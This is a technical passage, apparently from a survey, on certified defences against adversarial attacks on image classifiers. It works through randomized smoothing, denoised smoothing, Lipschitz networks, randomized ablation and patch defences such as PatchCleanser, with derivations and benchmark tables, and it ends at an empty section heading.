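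Every network they trained with augmentation alone had 0% robust accuracy, but most needed a larger subset. The subset size was 62 with Cutout, 71 with MixUp and 105 with RICAP, which assembles an image from pieces of four others. CutMix, the best choice in Rebuffi and colleagues' adversarial training, lowered it to 51. If successful perturbations were spread evenly, each additional value in the subset would roughly halve their number, so RICAP would have removed the great majority. An attacker using PGD needs only one of the remaining perturbations. With adversarial training the subset size was 277, counting only the images on which the attack could still succeed.

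## What can added noise guarantee when many noisy copies vote?

The robust accuracies reported so far all depend on which attacks the researchers tried. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input and takes a majority vote over a base classifier f's answers. If one class wins by enough votes, then provably no perturbation shorter than a certain length, the certified radius, can change the result. The proof covers every perturbation within that radius, so it holds even against an attacker who averages gradients over the noise.

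Lécuyer and others proved the first such guarantee using methods from data privacy. Cohen and colleagues then found the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the votes alone.

### Why the worst classifier is linear

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and f assigns a share p > 1/2 of the noisy copies of x to class A. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to x. We need to know how far A's share can fall when we know nothing about f except p.

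1. The noisy copies of x form a round Gaussian cloud centred on x. The copies of x + δ form an identical cloud centred on x + δ.
2. The worst classifier for the defender gives A to a share p of the first cloud and to as little of the second as possible. It should therefore answer A at the points that are most typical of the first cloud relative to the second. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics.
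3. At a point z, the density of the second cloud divided by that of the first is

$$\exp\left(\frac{2\,\delta\cdot(z-x)-\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

4. This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The worst classifier therefore answers A on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and B on the other, which makes it linear.
5. Along the direction of δ, the first cloud is a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a share p to lie on the A side, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The centre of the second cloud is ‖δ‖ closer to the boundary, so the share for A falls to

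$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

6. Class A still wins if this share is above one half, which is true whenever

$$\|\delta\| < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Ford and colleagues used the same formula to roughly estimate the distance to a network's nearest error. For the vote, the formula gives a guaranteed minimum distance, because no classifier with the same p does worse than the linear one.

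With more than two classes, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A is the winning class's share of the votes and p_B is the runner-up's. Without more information about f, no formula can guarantee a larger radius, because for any longer perturbation some classifier with the same vote shares gives the wrong answer.

### How far the guarantee reaches

If σ = 0.5 and 90% of the noisy copies vote for the same class, the certified radius is σ × Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the guarantee covers an attacker who changes one value by 0.64, or 100 values by 0.064 each.

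The guarantee does not cover the attacker in most of the tests described so far. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 12, 19 times the certified radius of 0.64. A perturbation of length 0.64 spread evenly over the image changes each value by 0.0016, less than half the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 image gives a 56 × 56 image and cuts the noise to a quarter, so the larger image can tolerate about four times as much noise and have four times the certified radius. But changing every value by a fixed amount also produces a perturbation with four times the ℓ2 length in the larger image, so higher resolution doesn't help against an ℓ∞ attacker.

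### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Calculate a lower bound on the candidate's true share, with at most a 0.1% chance (α = 0.001) that the true share is below it.
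4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

With 90,000 votes out of 100,000, the bound is about 0.897, and the radius at σ = 0.5 falls only from 0.64 to 0.63. With 90 votes out of 100, the bound is about 0.775 and the radius is 0.38.

The number of copies also limits the largest radius the defender can certify. If all n copies vote for the same class, the lower bound on that class's probability is α^(1/n), which gives a radius of about 3.8σ for 100,000 copies and 3.2σ for 10,000. At σ = 0.5, the defender can therefore certify a radius of at most about 1.9 with 100,000 copies. To certify a radius of 12 with the same number of copies, the defender would need noise with a standard deviation more than three times the full brightness range.

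The procedure treats every vote against the candidate as a vote for a single rival, so it abstains if the candidate has 45% of the votes and the runner-up 10%. In that case, the formula for several classes gives a radius of 0.29 at σ = 0.5.

Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card. Prediction without a certified radius is much faster because it only has to find the class with the most votes. With 100 noisy copies, it took 0.15 seconds and was 65% accurate at σ = 0.25. The model abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

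An attacker can exploit these abstentions. In the example with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, a perturbation of length 0.6 is within the certified radius but can cut the winner's share to 53%, which is too close to half for 100 votes to settle the winner. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winner keeps a clear lead. By the formula in step 5, the winner keeps at least 60% of the votes for perturbations of length up to 0.51.

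### The first ImageNet results

Certified accuracy at a radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on noisy ImageNet photographs and certified 500 test images. For each ℓ2 radius, the table lists the noise level that gave the highest certified accuracy.

| Noise level σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
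|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at radius 1.0 and 19% at radius 2.0 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at radius 3.0 |

An ordinary ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of about 76%, so obtaining the guarantee lowers clean accuracy by 9 points at the lowest noise level and 32 at the highest. The certified accuracies are lower bounds on robust accuracy, because an image without a certificate at radius 1.0 may still resist every attack of that length.

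The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier is usually right about noisy images. In high dimensions almost no noisy copy looks like a clean image, so the network has to train on noise. The theorem thus reduces adversarial robustness to an easier problem, accuracy in random noise. The vote does nothing for a linear classifier, but it can help a network because training can make the network accurate in noise, and the theorem turns that accuracy into a radius.

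### Better base classifiers

Most later work keeps the theorem and tries to raise p. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, used adversarial training, but attacked the smoothed classifier instead of the base classifier. Let F be the probability that the network gives the correct class. Their attack maximises

$$-\log\, \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[F(x+\delta+\eta)\right]$$

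This attack averages the probabilities over the noise before taking the logarithm. An earlier attack averaged the logarithms, and Cohen and colleagues found it ineffective. With two classes, the weight of each noisy copy in the gradient shows why. Taking the logarithm first gives each copy a weight of 1 − F, where F is the network's probability for the correct class, so the copies that the network already confidently misclassifies get the most weight. Averaging first makes the weight proportional to F(1 − F), which is largest for the copies the network is least sure about, whose votes an attacker can change.

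For each training image, Salman and colleagues ran this attack with one to eight noise draws and trained the network on noisy copies of the result. Certified accuracy on ImageNet rose from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at radius 2.0. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 43% to 58%, and to 63% with pre-training and extra unlabelled images. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably lower certified accuracy because it doesn't prepare the network for noise.

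Another approach removes the noise before classification. The theorem assumes nothing about f, so f can be a denoiser followed by a classifier, and the radius formula stays the same. Carlini, Tramèr, Kolter and others (2022) used a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to predict the noise in a picture. They chose the generation step whose noise level matches σ, then subtracted all of the predicted noise at once. This lets the defender use an existing classifier that was never trained on noise.

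The denoiser makes mistakes, however. If the true noise is ση and the model predicts ση̂, the classifier receives

$$x + \sigma(\eta-\hat{\eta})$$

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trained the classifier to handle these mistakes. For each training image, they changed the noise in the direction that raised the classifier's loss, denoised the noisy image and trained the classifier on the output. The ImageNet results below used only one step of this search and show certified accuracy on 100 images.

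| Classifier after the diffusion denoiser | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 62% | 54% | 30% | 13% |
| Fine-tuned on denoised images | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
| Fine-tuned on the hardest denoised images | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

Clean accuracy for the last row was 79% at the noise level used for the two smaller radii and 68% at the level used for the two larger ones. Since 2019, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 has risen from 37% to 64%. Part of the gain comes from using a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a much stronger classifier than ResNet-50. With only 100 test images, an accuracy of 74% has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the smaller differences between rows could be due to chance.

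The loss of clean accuracy is easier to see with a fixed classifier. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) used one with 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet. With one-step denoising and a vote, its clean accuracy on 250 images was 69.6% at σ = 1.0 and 46.8% at σ = 2.0. Their own method starts from pure noise and steers the denoising towards the input over many steps, while limiting the total information it uses about the input. At σ = 2.0, this raised clean accuracy by at most about one percentage point. They acknowledge that smoothing can still certify robustness only against small attacks and lowers accuracy on legitimate inputs.

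### Choosing the noise for each input

Raising the noise level σ allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy and certifies fewer images at small radii. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses σ separately for each input. A perturbation might change the chosen σ and invalidate the certificate, so the method uses one smoothed classifier to choose σ and another to classify the image. The certified radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, and the chance of a false certificate is at most the sum of their failure probabilities.

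These are their CIFAR-10 results with diffusion denoising. The first three rows use an existing classifier without fine-tuning, and the last row uses a fine-tuned one.

| Noise | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 7.3% |
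| Chosen per input | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 8.8% |

The zeros follow from the sampling limit. With 10,000 copies, voting can certify a radius of at most 0.8 at σ = 0.25 and 1.6 at σ = 0.5.

Choosing σ for each input gives higher accuracy than σ = 1.0 in every column, but σ = 0.5 alone, without fine-tuning, is more accurate in every column except the last. Sun and colleagues describe the result as strong performance at both small and large radii, which no single noise level achieves, but these results make the method mainly useful to a defender who wants some certificates at large radii without the low clean accuracy of σ = 1.0. It took 22.6 seconds per image, compared with 14.1 for a single noise level.

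### Criticism from a deterministic rival

The main alternatives to smoothing are networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that produced it. If a two-class network gives a score f(x) and has a constant of at most K, no perturbation shorter than |f(x)|/K can change its answer. Computing this certificate takes one pass through the network and no noise, and the certificate has no chance of being false.

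In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) present such a network with up to 2 billion parameters. They object that smoothing's certificates are wrong up to 0.1% of the time, which they consider unacceptable where security is critical. They also object that certifying each image takes thousands or tens of thousands of passes, so most studies test no more than 1,000 images.

The failure rate, α, can be lowered with fewer extra noisy copies than Hu and colleagues suggest. For a unanimous vote, the number of copies needed to certify a given radius is proportional to log(1/α), so going from a failure rate of one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles it. In the example with 90,000 votes out of 100,000, the defender could make the same change without any extra copies, and the radius would shrink by less than 1%. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy on ImageNet was not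 very sensitive to α. Sampling can never bring the failure rate to zero, though. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021) removes this limit for perturbations measured by the sum of all changes (the ℓ1 norm). It replaces independent noise with a scheme whose vote shares the defender can compute exactly.

The criticism about computation is harder to answer. Users need a certificate only when they want to know the radius, but even a prediction from 100 copies takes 100 times as much computation as an ordinary one. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times faster, with higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing. Its method treats the network as linear near the input and calculates the effect of the noise instead of relying on sampling alone. Neural networks are not exactly linear, so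 the results depend on the quality of that approximation, which plain sampling does not need.

Small test sets are a real weakness of the ImageNet results, though Cohen and colleagues certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

The strongest argument for smoothing over LipNeXt is that it certifies more images. On ImageNet at radius 1.0, LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 22.4% and a clean accuracy of 41.0%. Smoothing with a ResNet-50 had already reached 37% certified and 57% clean accuracy in 2019. Even at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), LipNeXt certifies only 41.2% of images, compared with the 49% that smoothing certified at radius 0.5.

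The comparison is closer on CIFAR-10. LipNeXt, trained with extra synthetic images, has 92.7% clean accuracy and certifies 68.6% at radius 0.28 and 55.8% at 0.42. The best classifiers from Salman and colleagues, also trained with extra data, certify 81% at 0.25 and 63% at 0.5. A defender who cares most about clean accuracy and fast predictions might still prefer LipNeXt.

### Uniform noise on every value

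A vote can also provide a guarantee when the noise is uniform, as it is in jitter. First suppose that every value receives noise between −a and a. The noisy copies of x then fill a cube with sides of length 2a, and the copies of x + δ fill the same cube shifted by δ. The share of the first cube that lies inside the second is

$$\prod_i \left(1-\frac{|\delta_i|}{2a}\right) \;\ge\; 1-\frac{\|\delta\|_1}{2a}$$

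where ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes. The two sets of copies are equally dense where the cubes overlap, so the attacker can remove votes only in the part of the first cube outside the overlap. The winner therefore loses at most ‖δ‖₁/2a of the vote, and it still has a majority if

$$\|\delta\|_1 < 2a\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) states the same result and credits it to Lee and others. With a = 1 and p = 0.9, the ℓ1 radius is 0.8, so the guarantee covers an attacker who changes seven points by 0.1 each.

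For ℓ1 attacks, uniform noise works better than Laplace noise, which earlier certificates used. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* lists the CIFAR-10 results of earlier methods. For networks trained on noise, certified accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 1.0 was 59.4% with uniform noise and 38.8% with the better of two Laplace methods. At a radius of 3.0, the figures were 29.2% and 7.1%. Without that training, certified accuracy with uniform noise was about 10% at every radius, no better than guessing among ten classes.

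The ℓ1 guarantee is weak against an attacker who changes every value. For a series of 100 points with a = 1 and p = 0.9, the exact overlap formula certifies changes of only up to 0.010 per point. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation (0.58) certifies changes of up to 0.074 per point. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) proves general upper limits on the radius that uniform noise can certify, by considering an attacker who shifts every value equally.

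### Why jitter loses the guarantee

Jitter, as Han defines it, adds uniform noise to each point with probability q and otherwise leaves the point unchanged. Suppose the attacker changes k points. If jitter leaves one of them unchanged in a copy of the clean series, that point keeps its original value. In a copy of the attacked series, the point has that value with probability zero, because it has either the altered value or the altered value plus uniform noise.

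A noisy copy could therefore have come from either series only if jitter hit all k attacked points, which happens with probability qᵏ. The noise ranges must also overlap as before, so the shared part is

$$q^k \prod_i \left(1-\frac{|\delta_i|}{2a}\right)$$

The product is taken over the k attacked points. The winner can lose every vote outside the shared part, so its majority is guaranteed only if the shared part is larger than 3/2 − p, where p is the winner's share of the vote. Even when the vote is unanimous, the shared part has to be more than one half.

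With uniform noise on every point, the shared part approaches 100% as the attacker's changes become smaller. With jitter, it never exceeds qᵏ, however small the changes are. If jitter hits three quarters of the points, the limits are:

| Points attacked | Largest possible shared part |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 3 | 42% |
| 10 | 6% |

A unanimous vote therefore guarantees nothing once the attacker changes three points, even by a millionth each. Jitter would have to alter more than 99.3% of the points to keep the shared part above one half when the attacker changes 100 of them.

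The classifier that causes this failure checks whether certain values exactly equal the original ones, which no trained network is likely to do. A vote over jittered copies may therefore be more robust than the calculation suggests, but the vote shares alone can't prove it.

Adding noise to a random subset of the input can be useful if the attacker can change only a few parts of it. In *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing*, Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023) randomly select parts of an input, such as pixels in an image or members of a social network, and add noise only to those. They give the classifier a list of the selected parts. Their certificate covers attacks within set limits on both the number of parts changed and the total size of the changes. Leaving the other parts clean helps accuracy, and they report a better balance between accuracy and robustness than when they add noise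 everywhere or remove the selected parts completely.

A defender who wants both jitter and an ℓ2 guarantee can also add Gaussian noise to every point. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues allows a random base classifier f, so jitter can count as part of f. The radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise alone. Jitter does not increase σ and may lower p.

Gaussian noise without a vote provides no certificate either. Han's networks classified a single noisy copy with σ = 0.3, against attacks that could change every point by up to 0.1. If Han had used a vote on a series of 100 points, the attack could have had an ℓ2 length of up to 1.0, so the winning class would have needed at least 99.96% of the votes for a guarantee.

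### Why a blur alone guarantees nothing

Kernel smoothing always gives the same output for a given input, so the model makes one prediction and there are no vote shares to measure. If K is the smoothing matrix, the model receives Kx before the attack and Kx + Kδ after it. The prediction is certain to stay the same if Kδ is zero, but with the kernel (¼, ½, ¼) this happens only for an alternating perturbation like the one in the four-point example. Any other δ changes the model's input, and smoothing doesn't guarantee that the prediction stays the same.

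The Lipschitz approach doesn't provide a guarantee for the blur either. Hu and colleagues use the rule that the Lipschitz constant of two steps in sequence is at most the product of their constants. A blur whose weights sum to 1 leaves a uniform shift unchanged, so its constant is at least 1 and can't lower the bound for the network that follows it. Any certificate has to come from that network, and for an ordinary network the product of the layers' constants is usually so large that the certified radius is close to zero.

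The vote in randomized smoothing limits how quickly the output can change. If p(x) is the share of votes for a class, Φ⁻¹(p(x)) can change by at most ‖δ‖/σ when the input moves by δ, however erratic the base classifier f is. A defender can add a blur to this method by blurring each copy after adding the Gaussian noise and before taking the vote. The blur then acts as a simple denoiser within f, and it increases the certified radius only if it helps the network classify more of the noisy copies correctly.

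## What does random masking protect against?

A vote over masked copies can also support a guarantee, but unlike Gaussian noise, masking suits attacks that change a few values by any amount. Suppose an attacker repaints eight pixels of a handwritten digit, and the defender classifies a copy that shows only 45 of its 784 pixels, picked at random. About 62% of such copies contain none of the eight, so the attack doesn't change the classifier's input. If the attacker changes all 784 pixels slightly, every copy shows only altered pixels.

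### Counting the copies an attacker can touch

Levine and Feizi (2019) turned this into a proof in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*. Each copy of the image keeps k of its d pixels and blanks the rest. As in randomized smoothing, the classifier labels each copy and returns the most common label. Suppose the attacker changes ρ pixels.

1. Draw one random set of k positions and apply it to both the clean image and the attacked one.
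2. If the set contains no altered pixel, the two copies are identical and get the same label.
3. Of the C(d, k) possible sets, C(d − ρ, k) contain no altered pixel. The share that contains at least one is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{d-\rho}{k}\Big/\binom{d}{k}$$

4. Only those copies can change their label, so no class can gain or lose more than Δ of the vote.
5. The winning class keeps its majority if its share on the clean image is above ½ + Δ.

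Nothing in the argument depends on the network or on what the attacker paints. With d = 784 and k = 45, it gives these figures:

| Pixels altered | Copies the attacker can touch (Δ) | Vote share the winner needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | above 55.7% |
| 4 | 21% | above 71% |
| 8 | 38% | above 88% |
| 11 | 48% | above 98% |
| 12 | 51% | no share is enough |

The guarantee therefore holds against an attacker who turns eight pixels from black to white, but not against one who changes twelve pixels by a single brightness level.

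Random masking can certify a prediction against altered points only if it blanks most of the input. If the defender blanks each point independently with probability b, the chance that all ρ altered points disappear is b^ρ, so the chance that at least one remains is Δ = 1 − b^ρ. Blanking half the points gives Δ = ½ for a single altered point, and the winning class would need more than 100% of the vote to be certified. A better proof can't remove this limit, because a base classifier that switched its answer whenever the altered value was left unmasked would turn a unanimous vote into a tie. To certify a prediction against eight altered points, the defender has to blank more than 91.7% of the input. Han's pointwise masking blanked half of each series, so even with a vote it could not have certified a prediction against one altered point.

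### How many pixels to keep

Keeping more pixels makes each masked copy easier to classify, but also more likely to include a pixel the attacker has altered. Levine and Feizi measured the median certificate, the largest number of altered pixels for which at least half of all test images are still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

| Dataset | Pixels kept | Clean accuracy | Median certificate |
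|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25 of 784 | 93.1% | 5 pixels |
| MNIST | 45 | 96.7% | 8 pixels |
| MNIST | 100 | 98.8% | 4 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.3% | 7 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 85.2% | 4 pixels |
| ImageNet | 500 of 50,176 | 52.8% | 0 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 61.0% | 16 pixels |
| ImageNet | 2,000 | 62.5% | 11 pixels |

The same networks without masking score 93.0% on CIFAR-10 and 76.2% on ImageNet, so masking lowers clean accuracy by about 15 points on each at the settings with the largest certificates. The ImageNet median is low mainly because the classifier gets so many images wrong. Among the 61% that the 1,000-pixel classifier gets right, the median is 33 pixels. The formula allows a maximum of 34 at that setting, so for at least half of these images, more than 98% of the masked copies are classified correctly, though each copy shows only 2% of the picture.

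These certificates allow a 5% chance of error per image, while Cohen and colleagues allowed 0.1%. When Levine and Feizi repeated the MNIST and ImageNet tests at 0.1%, with ten times as many copies, the medians did not change.

They also attacked the MNIST classifier with the Pointwise attack, a query attack that tries to change as few pixels as possible. It needed a median of 31 pixels, compared with 9 for an undefended network and 22 for the best earlier defence. The true figure lies between the certified 8 and the measured 31, and an attack with gradients averaged over many masks might well lower the upper figure. Against the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which had been trained to resist small changes to every pixel, the attack needed only 4 pixels, fewer than against the undefended one.

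What the defender puts in place of a missing pixel also matters. Lee and others had a similar scheme that replaced pixels with random values instead of blanks, and its median certificates were 4 pixels on MNIST and 1 on ImageNet. With random values the network can't tell which pixels are genuine. Levine and Feizi calculated that, for copies keeping about a tenth of an ImageNet-sized image, blanks preserve more than twice as much information about the original. They marked a blank with extra colour channels, so that it differed from black, white and grey. Filling blanks with the average grey worked almost as well, with a median of 7 pixels on MNIST instead of 8. (A time series that often passes through zero is a harder case, since a network may mistake a blank for a real reading.)

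Later work has raised the MNIST figure modestly. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) lists a median of 10 pixels for a tighter analysis of the same vote and 12 for a method that divides the pixels into fixed groups and classifies each group separately. Each pixel belongs to one group, so an altered pixel can change only one vote, and the method needs no random sampling.

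Pal and colleagues' own classifier, Box-NN, reaches a certificate of 13 pixels without masking. It stores labelled boxes, each with a permitted range for every pixel, and gives an image the label of the box whose ranges it violates at the fewest pixels. Altering one pixel changes each box's count of violations by at most one, so the certificate follows directly from the counts. But Pal and colleagues found such boxes hard to learn on anything more complicated than MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so masking remains the more practical choice for photographs.

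### Keeping a strip to avoid a patch

A sticker on a road sign changes many pixels, but they are all next to one another. A 5 × 5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image alters 25 pixels, too many for the scattered masks above. In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), each copy keeps one square block or one vertical strip instead. An m × m patch touches a strip of width s in only m + s − 1 of the w possible positions, and touches an s × s block in (m + s − 1)² of the hw positions in an image of height h and width w. For a 5 × 5 patch on CIFAR-10:

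| What each copy keeps | Pixels kept | Copies the patch can touch |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 25 | 46% |
| Scattered pixels | 50 | 72% |
| Scattered pixels | 128 | 97% |
| A strip 4 pixels wide | 128 | 25% |
| A 12 × 12 block | 144 | 25% |

Scattered masking certified 13.3% of images when it kept 25 pixels. It certified none when it kept 50 or more, because even a unanimous vote can't guarantee the prediction once the patch can touch more than half of the masked copies. Keeping a strip of the image instead certified 57.6%, with 83.8% clean accuracy. A strip 4 pixels wide gives the network about five times as many pixels as 25 scattered ones, but the patch can touch fewer of the copies.

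A CIFAR-10 image has only 32 strips, so the defender can classify all of them and count the votes exactly. The patch can touch at most eight strips, and each can move one vote from the winner to a rival, so the patch cannot overturn a lead of more than 16 votes. This certificate has no chance of being false. Exact counting alone raised certified accuracy by about seven percentage points over random sampling. On ImageNet, against a patch 42 pixels wide, the strip method certified 13.9% of images and had 44.6% clean accuracy.

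Levine and Feizi also ran an ℓ∞ attack on their strip classifier, computing gradients through all the strips at once. The classifier was somewhat less accurate than an undefended network under the same attack, so masking added no robustness to a perturbation spread over the whole image.

### Covering the patch

Keeping a narrow strip throws away most of the picture, whereas PatchCleanser (Xiang and others, 2022) blanks only enough to hide the patch. It uses no randomness. The defender prepares a set of masks so that, wherever a patch of the stated size is, at least one mask hides it completely. For a guarantee, the network must label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *MRCert*).

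The defender needs pairs of masks to decide which label is correct when the image carries a patch and one mask gives a different label from the unmasked image. The defender keeps that mask in place and adds each of the others in turn. If the first mask hides the patch, the second only removes more of the clean picture, and by the condition the label stays correct. If the first mask misses the patch, some second mask hides it and gives the correct label. A wrong label therefore changes under at least one second mask, so the defender returns the label that stays the same under all of them.

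In *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of patch defences includes these results:

| Defence | CIFAR-10, 2.4% patch: clean | Certified | ImageNet, 2% patch: clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strips | 83.9% | 56.2% | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| PatchCleanser, ResNet | 97.8% | 78.8% | 81.6% | 53.0% |
| PatchCleanser, vision transformer | 98.7% | 89.1% | 83.9% | 62.1% |

The CIFAR-10 patch is the same 5 × 5 square as before. The vision transformer scores 84.8% on ImageNet with no defence, so PatchCleanser lowers its clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. That is a far better trade-off than any guarantee from Gaussian noise, though it holds only against this one kind of attacker. The PatchCleanser networks also had the advantage of being larger, pre-trained on ImageNet, and trained on images with blanked squares (Cutout).

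Lyu and colleagues report 75.5% on ImageNet for their method, which saves time by using only single masks. They arrange the masks so that exactly six hide any given patch. If the labels disagree and one class appears exactly six times, the defender returns that class. But the attacker influences every copy in which the patch still shows. If a patch pushed exactly six of those copies to the same wrong class and left the rest unchanged, the defender would return that wrong class. A proof has to rule out such a patch, and covering each position six times doesn't rule it out. PatchCleanser's 62.1% is therefore the safer figure.

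Both kinds of guarantee depend on the number of patches. Two 5 × 5 patches placed apart can touch 16 of the 32 strips, enough to turn a unanimous vote into a tie. Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025), in *Filtered-ViT*, note that most patch defences assume a single patch. They put an adaptive median filter inside a vision transformer and measured 79.8% accuracy on clean ImageNet images and 46.3% under four patches, each covering 1% of the image. The 46.3% figure is for one existing attack, LaVAN, and does not guarantee the same accuracy against others.

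PatchCleanser's certificate also describes only a clean image, while a system in use receives images that may already carry a patch. If a patch has changed the network's label, the mask that hides the patch changes it back, so the masked and unmasked labels can't all agree. Zhou and colleagues show that the test for a certificate therefore fails on every successfully attacked version of a certifiable image. The defender may well recover the right label but can't guarantee it to the user. MRCert applies up to four masks and treats images differently depending on how many patches they seem to contain. At a patch size of 16 pixels, it reaches 35.1% certified accuracy on attacked ImageNet images, while PatchCURE, a successor to PatchCleanser, reaches 0%. Strip methods can also certify attacked images, but with their usual loss of clean accuracy.

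### Dropping pixels without a proof

Before randomized ablation was introduced, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran trained and tested networks on images with most of their values missing (*Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness*, 2019). They argued that neighbouring pixels largely repeat one another, so a network loses little when most are removed. With 90% of values dropped, a ResNet-110 scored 81.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.9% on full images. Varying the drop rate at random during training raised the score on the reduced images to 83.0% and let the defender choose the drop rate after training.

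They attacked with PGD, averaging each gradient over ten random masks. The attack could change up to 3% of the pixels, or make a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1 or an ℓ∞ norm of up to 16/255. Pixel values ranged from −1 to 1, so the last two budgets match the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 0.5 and 8/255. Higher drop rates increased robustness under all three budgets. Against the 3% attack, they also averaged the outputs for ten masked copies of each image and rejected images for which the prediction was too uncertain. With these additions, accuracy under attack at high drop rates was about the same as clean accuracy.

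That result goes far beyond what a vote can guarantee. Three per cent of a CIFAR-10 image is about 31 pixels, and at a 90% drop rate at least 96% of copies contain an altered value. Either the network tolerated a few wrong pixels in nearly every copy, or the attack was weak. There is some reason to suspect the attack, because with ten masks at a 90% drop rate, 35% of the input values are blank every time and have no gradient at that step, and the others appear in only one or two of the ten copies. An adaptive attacker would use far more masks or many more small steps, and would also look for perturbations that leave the network confident, to get past the rejection rule. Hosseini and colleagues call their results preliminary, and there is no certificate for the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets.

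### Masks inside the network

*RANDOM MASK* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2020) uses fixed masks inside the network. Before training, the defender picks neurons at random in the early layers and permanently removes them. The network then trains only on clean images. Since nothing is random at test time, a white-box attacker can compute exact gradients and does not need EOT.

The method looked excellent against transferred attacks. With 85% of the neurons in the early layers removed, accuracy was 90.3% on PGD examples made on an ordinary network at 8/255, compared with 86.0% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The comparison seems to favour Random Mask slightly, because its test images were apparently ones that an undefended network had classified correctly. The pattern of the masks mattered, as well as the number of neurons removed. Against a stronger transferred attack,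 removing 90% of the neurons at scattered positions gave 83.1% accuracy, while removing 90% of whole channels gave 19.3%.

White-box attacks gave a very different result:

| Early neurons removed | Clean accuracy | Transferred PGD, 16/255 | White-box PGD, 4/255 | White-box PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 3.0% | 3.4% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 26.5% | 9.1% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 91.8% | 47.8% | 19.9% | 3.3% |

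The white-box attack at 8/255 took only ten steps of 1/255, so a longer attack would probably reduce accuracy further. Adversarially trained networks keep about half of their accuracy at that budget. People have little trouble with most CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. Luo and colleagues object that many of the images that fool their network also fool people, and so may not count as adversarial examples, but the examples they display use budgets of 16/255 and above.

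Even the protection against transfer depends on the attacker's choice of surrogate. Under one-step FGSM at 16/255, the network with 70% of its early neurons removed kept 49% accuracy when the surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-18. When the surrogate also had 70% of its early neurons removed, the target's accuracy fell to 23%. Using the same masks as the target made no difference, so the attacker needs to know only that the defender uses masks, not which ones.

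## How do the transforms compare when tested side by side?

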